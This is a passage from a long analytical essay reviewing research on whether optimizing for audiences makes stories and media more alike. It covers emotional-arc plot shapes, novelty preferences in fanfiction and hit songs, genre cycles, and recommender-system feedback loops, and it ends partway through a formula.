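The last group's share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, while revenue per book fell. The catalogue in the sample grew 38-fold. It would have grown about thirteenfold by early 2026 even at a constant rate of release, because the sample contains only books released since 2023. Comparing only sales in the first 90 days after each book's release is fairer, and on that basis books without AI text released in 2025 earned less than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe these results as observational. The results fit the finding that established authors kept publishing, since an author can release more books and earn less from each.

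Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much novels share rare phrases, which is closer to measuring formula. They looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five other books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture". These phrases covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-earning novels with none, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The gap between human bestsellers and prize-listed books is about four times the gap between AI and human bestsellers. Shared phrases don't imply shared plots, though, and without figures for earlier decades we can't tell whether human bestsellers have always shared this much phrasing.

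### What a causal test would need

A causal test would need the texts of many novels written with and without such measurement, and a way to compare their plots as well as their wording. It could use the 2015 change in Kindle Unlimited's payment rule, or the service's spread abroad, because Amazon launched it in different countries in different years. If self-published novels in each country's language began to converge soon after the launch there, the service would be a plausible cause. If they converged everywhere at once, a worldwide fashion would be more likely.

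No study appears to have tested whether fiction has become more uniform as measurement has spread. Such a study would be best limited to books published before 2023, because later books contain growing amounts of AI text, which could account for any new similarity.

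## Do successful stories share plot shapes?

To compare the plots of thousands of novels, researchers need to turn each plot into numbers. The most popular method tracks the mood of the words rather than the events. It draws a line, called the emotional arc, that rises where words like "love" and "laughter" are common and falls where words like "death" and "prison" are. The idea goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who argued in a rejected master's thesis that every story has a shape that can be drawn on a graph, with time along the bottom and good or ill fortune up the side. He later said there was no reason such simple shapes couldn't go into a computer.

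The Rumpus' *Plotting Plot* (2015) reported that Matthew Jockers, an English professor at the University of Nebraska, had found six basic plot shapes in novels. In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) also found six, and that readers download books with some shapes more than others. If that is right, a publisher who optimizes for readers has only a few shapes to aim for, and stories could converge on them.

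### From words to a curve

Reagan and colleagues use a list that rates common words for happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. They average the ratings over the first 10,000 words of a book, then move this window forward in small steps, averaging again at each step, until they reach the end. If they take 100 readings from a 60,000-word novel, the window moves about 500 words each time, so neighbouring windows overlap by 95%, which smooths the curve.

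The window is long because word lists are unreliable on short passages. A list scores "she was never happy again" as positive because it contains the word "happy". Such methods usually do worse than chance on single sentences and become useful only when the errors average out over many pages. But a long window also erases brief events, so the arc of the last Harry Potter novel shows the main disasters and victories but not a kiss.

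To find shapes that many books share, the researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique in linear algebra. They line up the books in a table, with one row per book and one column per reading, and subtract the averages. SVD then finds a set of curves from which it can rebuild every arc by adding them in different amounts:

arc of a book = w₁ × curve 1 + w₂ × curve 2 + w₃ × curve 3 + …

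The curves are the same for all the books, and only the weights (w₁, w₂, ...) differ. Curve 1 is the one that accounts for the most variation among the books, curve 2 accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. A negative weight turns its curve upside down.

For these books, curve 1 rises steadily, curve 2 falls and then rises, and curve 3 rises, falls and rises again. Turning each one upside down gives the other three of the six shapes.

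### Six shapes in 1,327 books

The books came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old works. Reagan and colleagues kept English books of 20,000 to 100,000 words that the library catalogued as fiction and that people had downloaded more than 40 times, which left 1,327. They then matched each book to the shape it most resembled. Reagan's *Towards a Science of Human Stories* (2017), a dissertation that includes the same study, gives these figures for the six shapes and the next most popular one:

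| Shape | Mood | Books | Median downloads | Mean downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | Rise | 133 | 80 | 296 |
| Tragedy | Fall | 407 | 83 | 255 |
| Man in a hole | Fall, rise | 148 | 76 | 241 |
| Icarus | Rise, fall | 171 | 97 | 252 |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, rise | 73 | 89 | 221 |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 139 | 94 | 362 |
| Two holes in a row | Fall, rise, fall, rise | 66 | 105.5 | 497 |

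The six shapes are the best match for 81% of the books, but even the closest shape may fit a book poorly. Curve 1, in its rising and falling forms together, accounts for 30% of the variation among the arcs, and reaching 80% takes twelve curves. Most books are mixtures of curves. The labels can also mislead, since one of the purest "tragedies" in the collection is *Lady Susan*, Jane Austen's comic novella about a scheming widow.

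Electric Literature's *Data Analysis of Novels Reveals… Nothing New* objected that the six building blocks are really only two, rising and falling. It also accused the researchers of choosing the six possibilities in advance, which is unfair, because the curves came from SVD. But the first objection has merit. A smooth curve with at most two turns can have only six shapes, because it can have zero, one or two turns and can start by rising or falling. So the finding is that the mood of a book, averaged over 10,000 words at a time, mostly changes direction only once or twice.

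Reagan and colleagues base their case on agreement among three methods. Besides SVD, they used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every book on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and a self-organizing map, a small neural network that places similar arcs near one another on a grid. The agreement is looser than the paper's summary suggests. Four shapes cover 98% of the books in the clustering, the map produced five shapes, and Cinderella is in neither set. The methods also sort the books differently. Man in a hole accounts for 30% of them in the clustering but 11% under SVD.

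Reagan and colleagues name Icarus, Oedipus and two holes in a row as the most popular arcs. But the arcs' median downloads range only from 76 to 105.5, and the highest median is based on 66 books. The means differ more, but the researchers discount them because a few famous titles can dominate an average. They also call downloads "only a rough proxy" for success. A download may reflect a school reading list, and the sample excludes books with 40 downloads or fewer, so it can't be used to compare hits with real flops.

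### The same shapes in films

Del Vecchio, Kharlamov and colleagues (2018) used a better measure of success, box-office revenue, in *The Data Science of Hollywood*. They scored each word in the English subtitles of 6,174 films as positive, neutral or negative, smoothed each film's scores into a 100-point curve, and sorted the curves into clusters. They tried four to twelve clusters and settled on six because more gave near-duplicates. The six matched the shapes from the books.

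Man in a Hole was the most common shape, with 1,598 films, and the most lucrative. Its films took an average of $37.5 million in their domestic market, usually the United States, compared with $32.6 million for the whole sample. They averaged $6.6 million more than all other films, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. No other shape earned significantly more than the rest, and films in which fortunes only fell earned $3.5 million less.

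Despite the average gap of $6.6 million, revenues vary so much from film to film that whether a film is a Man in a Hole accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation. The medians favor the shape somewhat more, at $13.5 million for Man in a Hole films against $9.7 million overall.

Budgets may explain much of the Man in a Hole advantage. Among the 3,051 films for which Del Vecchio and colleagues had budget estimates, the domestic advantage shrank to $5.2 million and was no longer significant at the 5% level. They argue that budgets can't be the explanation, partly because some other shapes had similar budgets without similar earnings. But Man in a Hole films cost about $3.7 million more than the others on average, and they also found that an extra million in budget goes with roughly an extra million in domestic revenue. At that rate, the difference in budgets alone would produce about 70%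 of the gap. This is a rough calculation from averages, and a proper answer would need a model that includes both budget and shape.

The study also looked for shapes that suit particular budgets, and concluded that any shape can be profitable with the right combination of budget and genre. Films with the Icarus shape, for example, did well if they cost under $1 million and badly if they cost between $50 million and $100 million. But six shapes and eight budget ranges give 48 combinations to test, so two or three would pass the 5% threshold by luck.

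Man in a Hole films had slightly lower ratings on the Internet Movie Database than the sample as a whole (6.45 out of 10, against 6.52), and critics also scored them lower, though they attracted more ratings and reviews. Del Vecchio and colleagues conclude that such films are the most talked about but not the best liked. Rags to Riches films had the highest user ratings and earned less than average. A producer who treats revenue as approval would therefore favour a different shape from one who goes by viewers' ratings, if the differences are large enough to act on.

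The most successful arc also differs between the books and the films. Del Vecchio and colleagues count Man in a Hole among the successful shapes in the earlier study of books, but the popular arc there was two holes in a row, and books with a single hole had the lowest median downloads in the table. Chu and Roy (2017) studied short online videos, and according to Del Vecchio and colleagues, the most popular arc there was closer to Icarus and ended in a steep decline. Del Vecchio and colleagues suggest that length may matter, because a long book dilutes an unhappy fall that would be unpleasant in a two-hour film, but this doesn't explain very well why eight-minute videos with unhappy endings were popular.

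### Can smoothing make the shapes?

Before either of these studies appeared, critics had raised a more basic problem with Jockers's program, Syuzhet. It smoothed its curves with a Fourier transform, which breaks a line into regular waves, and kept only the slowest waves. In 2015 Annie Swafford, a scholar of digital humanities, tested it on James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. As Jockers describes the test, Swafford replaced a third of the book's scores with neutral values. The new curve was nearly identical to the old one, so the program was drawing rises and falls even where the scores were flat.

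Jockers replied that the distortion was useful because it restored information Swafford had removed. Vonnegut cared about where the highs and lows fall relative to each other, so Jockers aimed to dramatize the shifts in mood rather than reproduce every score. But no one could independently check whether the restored information was correct.

The historian Ben Schmidt then found a fault that was harder to defend. The Fourier method treats a story as a repeating signal, so it bends the end of the curve toward the beginning. It showed the mood rising at the end of *Madame Bovary*, even though the heroine poisons herself. Jockers conceded in "Requiem for a low pass filter" that another kind of smoothing did better. But engineers suggested repairs to the Fourier method, and Jockers added one that reduced the distortion at the ends.

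Even a flawless filter would not settle how much to smooth a curve. Underwood (2015), in *why its hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet*, pointed out that the relevant scale might be a scene in one novel and half the book in another, so we can't judge whether a curve is too smooth until we say what question we are using it to answer.

This dispute affects the film study, which used Syuzhet. By then the program offered a discrete cosine transform, which also builds curves out of waves but doesn't force the two ends to meet. Del Vecchio and colleagues applied it to every film before sorting the films into clusters. Since every film's curve was already built from waves, clusters that looked like slow waves only weakly confirmed the shapes found in books.

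### Can chance make the shapes?

The 2016 result impressed even sceptics because SVD doesn't assume waves. Scott Enderle, who had taken part in the debate over Syuzhet, admits in *A Plot of Brownian Noise* that he was startled to see wave-like curves come out anyway. He then found a simpler explanation in the mathematics of random walks.

A random walk is a line in which each point equals the previous one plus a random step up or down. Neighbouring points are always close together, so slow changes account for most of the differences between walks, even though no single walk is predictable. SVD picks out the slowest change first, which is half a wave, or a single slope. The second is a full wave, which makes a valley, and the third is one and a half waves, with two turns. These three curves and their upside-down versions are the six shapes of stories. Enderle generated 2,000 random walks,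 ran SVD on them and got curves almost identical to those in the paper. Clustering the walks also gave groups with similar shapes, though the groups changed a little from run to run. Enderle did not try to reproduce the self-organizing map.

Biophysicists had already encountered this problem. The Kolář lab's *Emotional Arcs and Random Diffusion* (2017) describes work by Berk Hess, who explained why a closely related method produces cosine waves from random motion.

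Reagan and colleagues had tested their result against a different kind of chance. They shuffled the words of each book, generated nonsense from its word pairs, and repeated the analysis on both kinds of text. The results were much weaker. Variation dropped to 45% of that in real stories, and the last two clusters to merge were 1,400 units apart instead of 7,000.

Schmidt (2016), in *Plot arceology 2016*, thought this test far too easy. It is like claiming to predict the stock market because share prices are more regular than random digits. Prices stay near yesterday's level, but that doesn't tell anyone where they will go next. Enderle added that dividing the random walks by ten, which shrinks the numbers without changing the shapes, reproduces the contrast between real and shuffled books.

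The shuffling test does establish that mood persists from page to page, as when funeral words recur throughout a chapter set at a funeral. But mood persists in almost any connected prose, and some of the texts analyzed weren't stories. An early version of the study by Reagan and colleagues used 1,737 texts. Schmidt opened 50 of them at random and counted 20 novels or short stories, 12 collections and 18 works of non-fiction. The texts included instructions for building bird houses. The published version used a stricter filter, but one of its two best examples of Rags to riches is a book of arguments about whether *The Picture of Dorian Gray* is immoral.

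### Replies to the random-walk argument

The argument shows that chance alone can produce the six shapes, but not that it did. In the researchers' defence, the Kolář lab pointed out that random walks give cosines, but things that look like cosines need not be random, and suggested that people may simply like stories that rise and fall in that way. Schmidt likewise allowed that slow waves could be useful building blocks for describing moods, whatever their origin.

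Enderle tested what SVD would return if stories really did share plots. Enderle took three arbitrary curves, hid one in each of 2,000 random walks, and ran the analysis again. The altered walks looked like any others by eye, but SVD now returned lumpy, irregular curves. Since it had returned smooth curves for the books, Enderle concluded that the books probably contain no hidden master plots. The test would miss a master plot that was itself a smooth wave, which is the possibility the Kolář lab had in mind.

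Enderle also left open whether the mood of a novel wanders like a random walk, because heavy smoothing can make unrelated numbers look like one. When Enderle smoothed unrelated numbers with a window a twentieth as long as the series, the result was easy to tell from a random walk. With a window a fifth as long, the first six curves looked like those in the paper, but the next six didn't. With a window half as long, the difference disappeared. In the 2016 study, the 10,000-word window covers a tenth of the longest books and half of the shortest.

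The published figures suggest that the books aren't pure random walks. In theory, after subtracting each walk's average, the k-th curve accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variation, or 61% for the first curve. In the books, the first curve accounted for 30%. Quick random fluctuations on top of a slow drift could also lower the share, so this difference doesn't by itself suggest deliberate structure.

The other feature, an imbalance between falling and rising plots, is harder to attribute to noise. A random walk is as likely to rise as to fall, yet 407 books matched the falling line and only 133 the rising one. The clustering found a similar imbalance, with 32% of books falling and 5% rising. The vocabulary in these books tends to darken as they go on, perhaps simply because stories often start with introductions and save the crisis for later.

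### What the curves leave out

Later researchers have mostly taken the six shapes as given. In a student project, *Shapes of Stories*, Savasan scored 1,627 screenplays in twenty chunks each and again got six shapes. In *Three Stage Narrative Analysis*, Khan, Ahsan and Hameed (2025) sort film scripts into the six existing shapes, so their method could not find a seventh. They also rate words by how stirring they are instead of how happy they are. They still label films as Cinderella or Oedipus, even though a chase scene and a wedding may score alike on the new scale.

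Even a perfect measure of mood would not measure plot, because, as Reagan and colleagues acknowledge, quite different events can produce the same falling line. Schmidt noted that Vonnegut's graph had fortune on its vertical axis, and that cheerful words aren't the same as good luck. Schmidt would rather track tension, since many television dramas move from crime to punishment, or from disease to cure, without anyone's fortunes rising or falling much. Ted Underwood, commenting on Schmidt's post, described a casual attempt to tell Shakespeare's tragedies from his comedies by their emotional arcs, which found no significant difference.

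That failure matters here because a story's ending is a large part of what makes it formulaic. Every romance must end happily, but if the reconciliation takes up the last 2,000 words of the book, it supplies only a fifth of the final 10,000-word reading. The couple may still be miserable in the other 8,000 words. Two romances with identical plots could have different arcs if one author describes the misery at greater length, and a romance can share its arc with a war novel. So the arcs can neither confirm nor rule out the kind of sameness that readers complain about.

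Audience measurement did not create any plot shapes these books share. Most of Project Gutenberg's authors died long before anyone could count downloads, so they can't have written to increase their download counts. If the shapes are real, they are old storytelling habits. Those counts come from modern readers choosing among finished books, and would look the same even if no author had ever considered the market.

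The film study has a similar gap. Studios watch revenue, and a quarter of the films in the sample follow the Man in a Hole shape, but the analysis pools films from different years, so it doesn't show whether that share has changed. If studios were learning from the box office, the share should have grown over time, and grown faster at studios that test their films on audiences. A steady share would suggest that Hollywood has always told this kind of story, or that the smoothing produces this shape whatever the plot.

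## Do audiences reward the familiar or the new?

Psychologists have long thought that people most enjoy things that are moderately novel, because very familiar things are boring and very strange ones are confusing. On this view, a publisher with a successful romance should make the next one follow it fairly closely. A graph of liking against novelty would then be a hump, called the Wundt-Berlyne curve after Wilhelm Wundt and Daniel Berlyne. But liking might instead fall steadily as novelty rises, or it might be high for the most familiar and the strangest works and low in the middle.

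These curves would lead an optimizer to very different results. Suppose a publisher repeatedly makes small changes to a hundred romances and keeps each change that readers like. If liking falls steadily with novelty, each change takes a book closer to the average romance, and the hundred books end up nearly identical. If liking peaks at moderate novelty, the changes stop at some distance from the average. The books could still differ a good deal, since one might get there by having a heroine of eighty and another by taking place on an oil rig. If liking is high at both extremes, the result depends on where each book starts, and the books separate into a very familiar group and a very strange one.

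Output is certain to converge only if audiences like a work less the more unfamiliar it is. If they prefer moderate novelty, output could still converge if every publisher chose the same new setting, such as an oil rig, but oil rigs would soon become part of the average and no longer seem new.

### Fan stories

Fanfiction is a good place to compare these curves because it is free and hardly anyone advertises it. Fans write new stories about existing characters, such as Sherlock Holmes or Harry Potter, and post them online. *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (Jing, DeDeo and colleagues, 2019) used stories from 23 fandoms, or fan communities, on the Archive of Our Own. The first version covered 609,812 stories. A 2023 revision, under a new title, covers 671,908 English stories of more than 500 words and leaves out crossovers, which mix characters from different fandoms.

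In both versions, the researchers compared each story with the average of those posted in the same fandom over the previous six months. The first version compared their words:

novelty = 1 − cosine similarity(story, average story)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the story uses the same words as the average in the same proportions, and 0 if the two share no words. The revision keeps this measure as a check but relies mainly on topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. A program estimates how much of each story belongs to each of 100 topics, and the novelty score measures how far this mix is from the average. One of the highest scores went to a Marvel story consisting of "I am Groot" repeated 437 times.

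The Archive records how many times people open a story (hits) and how many people like it (kudos), as well as comments and bookmarks. Jing and colleagues controlled for the fandom, the number of chapters, how much the author had written, the age rating, any content warnings, and whether the story featured one of the fandom's five most popular relationships.

Familiar stories did better on all four measures. A novelty score 0.1 higher was associated with about 11.8% fewer kudos, so a story that scored 0.6 would get roughly 31% fewer than one that scored 0.3. A curved fit gave a lopsided U, with kudos rising again for the most novel stories, but that rise is uncertain because the margins of error there are wide.

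The first version of Jing and colleagues' fanfiction study concluded that readers prefer the familiar, apart from a few very strange stories that became popular. The revision keeps that result and adds that the ratio of kudos (likes) to views is highest at moderate novelty, as the Wundt-Berlyne curve predicts. Jing and colleagues conclude that familiarity attracts readers, and that those readers then enjoy novelty. Ars Technica's *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory* (2025) reported the same conclusion when the study appeared in a journal.

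An optimizer would therefore choose different stories depending on the signal it used. Suppose 1,000 people open a familiar story and 6% leave kudos, while 600 open an unusual one and 8% do. The familiar story gets more kudos, 60 to 48, but the unusual one gets more kudos per hit.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first. People who open a story told entirely in text messages have usually seen the format in its description and chosen it anyway, so their approval doesn't show whether the people who passed it over would have liked it. Familiar stories also tend to have more chapters, which lowers their ratio of kudos to hits, because a reader who comes back for every new chapter adds many hits but can leave kudos only once. The researchers allowed for the number of chapters, though perhaps not perfectly. When they measure novelty by words instead of topics, the hump disappears and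 the ratio has two peaks, one at low novelty and one at high.

Fanfiction readers may also be unusually fond of the familiar, since they come for characters they already know. Jing and colleagues note that these readers are disproportionately young, female and from English-speaking countries. But people also ask AI models for familiar material. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds that repetition, fanfiction and erotica stand out in AI-generated fiction. One user asked for a particular pair of characters and specified their personalities and new outfits, in more detail than an archive's tags allow. The paper suggests that these genres may be common partly because the web contains so much of them, and partly because language models are good at producing endless variations.

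### Hit songs

Studies of songs provide more evidence that audiences reward novelty. In *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, Askin and Mauskapf (2017) examined nearly 27,000 songs that reached the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1958 and 2016. They described each song by eleven features, including tempo, key and "danceability", and measured its similarity to every song on the chart in the previous year. They then multiplied each similarity by the similarity between the two songs' genres, so that resemblance across genres counted for less. A song's typicality is the average of these scores. The mean typicality was 0.81, and songs typically fell within about 0.06 of it.

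Askin and Mauskapf found that songs did best when they differed somewhat, but not too much, from recent hits, and that most would have done better if they had been less typical. The effect is small, though: a song with a typicality of 0.75 stayed on the chart for about 11.5 weeks, compared with 11 weeks for an average song. The Beatles' "Come Together", which reached number one in 1969, had a typicality of only 0.66, largely because it was less energetic and less cheerful than its rivals.

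Every song in this sample had already reached the chart, which may make novelty look more helpful than it is. A strange song probably needs some other strength, such as a very good tune, to get that far. If so, the strange songs on the chart have better tunes on average than the ordinary ones, and some of the success that seems to come from their strangeness comes from their tunes. Askin and Mauskapf acknowledge the selection problem, though they found that charting songs were only slightly more typical than other music. The fanfiction study avoids this problem by including stories that almost nobody read.

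Jonah Berger and Grant Packard's *Are Atypical Things More Popular?* (2018) found that the more a song's lyrical topics differed from those usual in its genre, the more popular it was. Popularity rose steadily with difference instead of peaking at a moderate level. The study covered 1,879 songs from seven genres on Billboard's download charts and controlled for the artist and radio play, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Climb the Charts, Write Lyrics That Stand Out*. The Marketing Science Institute's *Insights on Popularity* reports that lyrics 16% more distinctive were associated with a chart position one place higher.

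The study's best evidence comes from 410 songs that were on two genre charts at once. These songs generally ranked higher on the chart where their lyrics were more unusual. Since the song was the same on both charts, a better tune or a more famous singer can't explain the difference. But the other songs on each chart might explain it. If both charts counted the same downloads, a song could rank higher on one because the other songs there sold less.

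The pattern did not hold in every genre. Berger told Knowledge at Wharton (2018) that lyrics hardly mattered in dance music and that in pop, similar songs did better than different ones.

Experiments on music also tend to support the hump. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 studies and judged 50 of them compatible with it. However, they counted a study as compatible even if its results fitted only part of the hump, such as a line that only rises or only falls. The hump does clearly rule out a U, and some evidence on very strange music also counts against a U. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert note that people in a few earlier studies rated extreme music close to the lowest possible score, and still did after hearing it again.

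### Why the results differ

The fanfiction and music studies may be measuring different decisions. A reader has to choose a story before reading it, usually from a title, a summary and some tags. Someone searching for a Holmes and Watson romance won't find a story about Mrs Hudson, however good it is. People often hear songs on the radio without choosing them, and they can sample one in three minutes. The results for kudos per hit and for songs are consistent if familiarity mainly helps people choose and novelty mainly helps them enjoy what they have chosen.

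The studies also have no common scale of novelty. A Sherlock Holmes story that is very novel within its fandom may be only moderately unusual compared with all fiction, because it still features Holmes. If approval rises with novelty in one sample and falls in another, the two samples could be on opposite sides of the same hump-shaped curve. Jing and colleagues cite several studies in favour of such a curve, including Sreenivasan's study of film keywords, in which films of middling novelty earned the most. But middling novelty on that scale can't be matched to any particular score for a song or a fan story.

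A work can be familiar because a person has encountered it before or because it resembles other works. Chmiel and Schubert separated the two in *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*. They played five pieces of music ten times each to 94 people over three weeks. Liking rose steadily with familiarity, but it was highest for moderately unusual pieces. So people may prefer moderately unusual music and still like it more as they get to know it.

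### Repetition

Any of these curves can shift while a person reads. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. In many experiments with pictures, people like an image more after seeing it a few times, then less as the repetitions continue.

People seem to tire of music less easily than of formula fiction. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) reports an experiment in which people heard 40 unfamiliar excerpts 28 times each over about four weeks. The researchers expected people to tire of the simple excerpts, but liking kept rising for simple and complex ones alike. Madison and Schiölde note that in earlier research, liking fell mainly when the music was artificial or consisted of a single melodic line, or when listeners heard the repetitions in one session. Their own listeners heard each excerpt,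 which lasted around a minute, about once a day. That is less intensive than reading six similar romance novels in two weeks.

If readers tire of formulas, the best story to give them next depends on what they have already read. Suppose a reader would give a governess romance 7 out of 10 and a ghost story 6, but takes off half a point for every earlier story of the same kind. A reader new to both kinds would rate the romance higher. But ten romances in a row would score 7, 6.5, 6 and so on down to 2.5, for a total of 47.5 points, while six romances and four ghost stories would total 55.5. A company that tested each story only on new readers would publish nothing but romances and would not foresee that readers would get bored.

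Askin and Mauskapf found evidence of something like this when they also followed each song from week to week. The recording stayed the same, but its typicality changed as other songs entered and left the chart. When the other songs on the chart became more like it, a song tended to do worse the next week. An increase in typicality of one standard deviation was associated with losing about 0.6 extra places a week. This too is a small effect, since songs typically move about seven places. For the most unusual songs, however, the arrival of similar ones helped, perhaps because listeners found them easier to categorize.

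Comparing each song with itself controls for differences in the quality of the tunes. But it doesn't prove that listeners were bored. When two similar songs are on sale, some people who would have bought the first will buy the second instead, even if they aren't tired of the style.

The fanfiction results seem to point the other way, since stories similar to many recent ones attracted the most readers. But the data cover what the Archive had published, not what each person had read. A new fan may be reading the most common plot for the first time. Someone who has read fifty versions may have stopped reading them, but total hits and kudos would barely reflect that in a fandom that is still growing. Testing for habituation would require individual reading histories. Researchers could use a reading app to test whether people are less likely to finish a story after several similar ones, ideally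 by randomly assigning which readers get the similar stories.

Preference training for AI models usually has the same limitation, because judges compare a couple of answers at a time and seldom see many versions of the same story.

### Cycles of genres

If readers tire of formulas, optimizing for approval could make stories alike at any one time, but the dominant formula would change over the decades. Moretti (2003), in *Graphs, Maps, Trees*, found a pattern like this in British fiction. Novels told in letters dominated from 1760 to 1790, gothic novels from 1790 to 1815, and historical novels from 1815 to the 1840s. Each wave lasted 25 to 30 years, and each new form took off only after the previous one had begun to decline.

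A genre's first successful example could appear long before the genre became popular. Horace Walpole published *The Castle of Otranto* in 1764, but few writers produced gothic novels until about 1790. Walter Scott abandoned an early draft of *Waverley* in 1805 and published the novel in 1814, just as gothic fiction was collapsing. Moretti thinks a historical novel published much earlier could not have changed the market, because readers were still attached to gothic fiction.

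To explain why forms decline, Moretti first quotes the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky, who believed that readers become habituated to every literary form, which at first makes them notice things afresh but ends as a habit they no longer notice. Moretti later came to prefer another explanation, in a passage from the later book quoted by A Working Library. Several genres tended to disappear together, which is hard to explain if each was wearing out at its own pace, so Moretti concluded that their readers had disappeared as one generation replaced another.

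Library loan records that covered the same borrowers for decades could tell these two explanations apart. If readers tire of a formula, its heaviest readers should give it up first. If tastes differ by generation, older readers should stay loyal while younger ones never take it up.

The neat waves may also result partly from how Moretti dated the genres. Riddell (2011), in *Toward a Demography of Literary Forms*, supports an earlier criticism that too many of the dates fall at the ends of decades, such as 1740 to 1820 for the courtship novel. Riddell proposes a repeatable method, dating a genre by the years in which about 90% of its novels appeared, and demonstrates it on two of Moretti's 44 genres. Riddell also suggests a third explanation for the waves. If writers, readers and publishers can support only a limited number of genres at once, new genres can take hold only when old ones decline,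 so genres would replace one another even if readers never got bored.

Some genres last longer than a generation. In *The Life Cycles of Genres*, Underwood (2016) trained programs to recognize genres from their wording, to test whether genres displace one another every generation. Barré (2025), in *Computational Analysis of the Birth of the Detective Novel*, reports that this approach has found genres to be stable. Romance has outlasted several generations of readers, keeping its happy ending while its heroines changed. Perhaps readers tire of particular variations much faster than of the formula itself.

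Kim and Askin (2024), in *Feature-Based Structures of Opportunity*, studied the American charts from 1958 to 2016. They found that new musical genres were more likely to emerge when songs had become similar in sound but varied in lyrics, or the reverse, and not simply when songs had become alike in every way.

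## Do recommendation algorithms and competition make works more alike?

People can tire of a formula, or take to a new one, only after they come across it. On large platforms, what they come across depends heavily on a recommender system, a program that chooses which works to show each person. Netflix subscribers watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it through recommendations, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*.

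A recommender could lead people to choose the same works, and it could also lead authors to write similar ones. Researchers have run large experiments on what people choose, but most research on what authors write is theoretical.

### The feedback loop

The most common kind of recommender in online shops uses collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past choices resemble yours and shows you what else they chose. It needs only records of what people clicked on or bought, not information about plots or characters. But the recommender itself influenced many of those clicks and purchases.

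Suppose an app offers a ghost story and a governess romance that readers like equally, and 70% of readers open whichever is at the top of the screen. The app puts the romance first, so 700 of the first 1,000 readers open it. A program that treats opens as a sign of taste will estimate that readers prefer the romance by more than two to one, and will keep it at the top. If the ghost story had started there, the program would have estimated that readers prefer the ghost story.

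To study the long-term effects, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user had fixed tastes and picked one item per step. Users mostly knew what they would like, but an item's position in the list also affected their choices. For a user to pick the tenth item over the first, it had to appeal to them about six times as much.

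They compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' features to each user's tastes, one relied on the choices of a user's friends, and one used matrix factorization, which infers hidden tastes from the pattern of everyone's choices. The other two, included for comparison, were a random list and an "ideal" list based on what each user would enjoy. People with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same things, so the ideal list shows how much overlap is healthy.

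The measure of overlap between two users is the Jaccard index:

overlap = items both users chose ÷ items at least one of them chose

If two people have each read 50 stories and have 20 of those stories in common, they have read 80 different stories between them, and their overlap is 20/80, or 0.25.

When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal list, but the difference then disappeared. When they retrained the recommenders at every step on the latest choices, all four practical recommenders made similar users' choices more alike than the ideal list did. This extra similarity kept growing and brought users no extra enjoyment. Among users paired at random, the popularity ranking increased overlap the most and matching by features increased it the least. The users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the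 ideal list were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'.

The loop is avoidable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the recorded choices to account for what the recommender had shown people, which reduced the overlap and increased enjoyment.

This simulation gave new items random features regardless of what people had picked before, so only the choices could converge. It did not model authors responding to what was popular.

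The loop can also uncover tastes that ordinary use would have left hidden. Zhang (2026) reports an experiment on a short-video platform that promoted "sleep reminder" content to reduce late-night viewing. Instead, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Zhang explains that the campaign showed this content to people who wouldn't normally have seen it, that many of them liked it, and that the recommender learned to show more of it.

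### Individual and aggregate diversity

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) compares customers who saw recommendations with a group who saw none, which most researchers lack. For two weeks in August 2013, one of North America's largest retailers ran an experiment on 1.1 million visitors to its Canadian website. About a tenth of them saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed. Another tenth saw products that buyers of the item had also bought. The rest saw no panel.

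Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales. The retailer sorts its stock into several hundred small categories, such as speakers or comedy films. Among visitors who saw what others had bought, the top category accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% among visitors without recommendations. The top five accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10%.

Individual shoppers, however, did not buy a narrower range of things. In films, each buyer's range grew because the recommendations encouraged people to try other genres, but many of them tried the same one, comedy. Only 993 people in the experiment bought a film, so the figures for films are less certain than those for the shop as a whole. Most people who bought anything bought just one item in the two weeks, so the variety in one person's shopping is also hard to measure.

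Less popular products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained more, so the less popular products' share of total sales fell. A writer of unusual novels may still be better off with a smaller share of a bigger market.

An experiment at Spotify produced the opposite pattern. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they saw a shelf of ten podcasts on their home screen. For about half of them, a program chose the podcasts based mainly on the music they listened to. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

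The personal selections raised the number of podcasts played by 28.9%, entirely because more people tried one. To measure how varied each person's listening was, Holtz and colleagues used entropy:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

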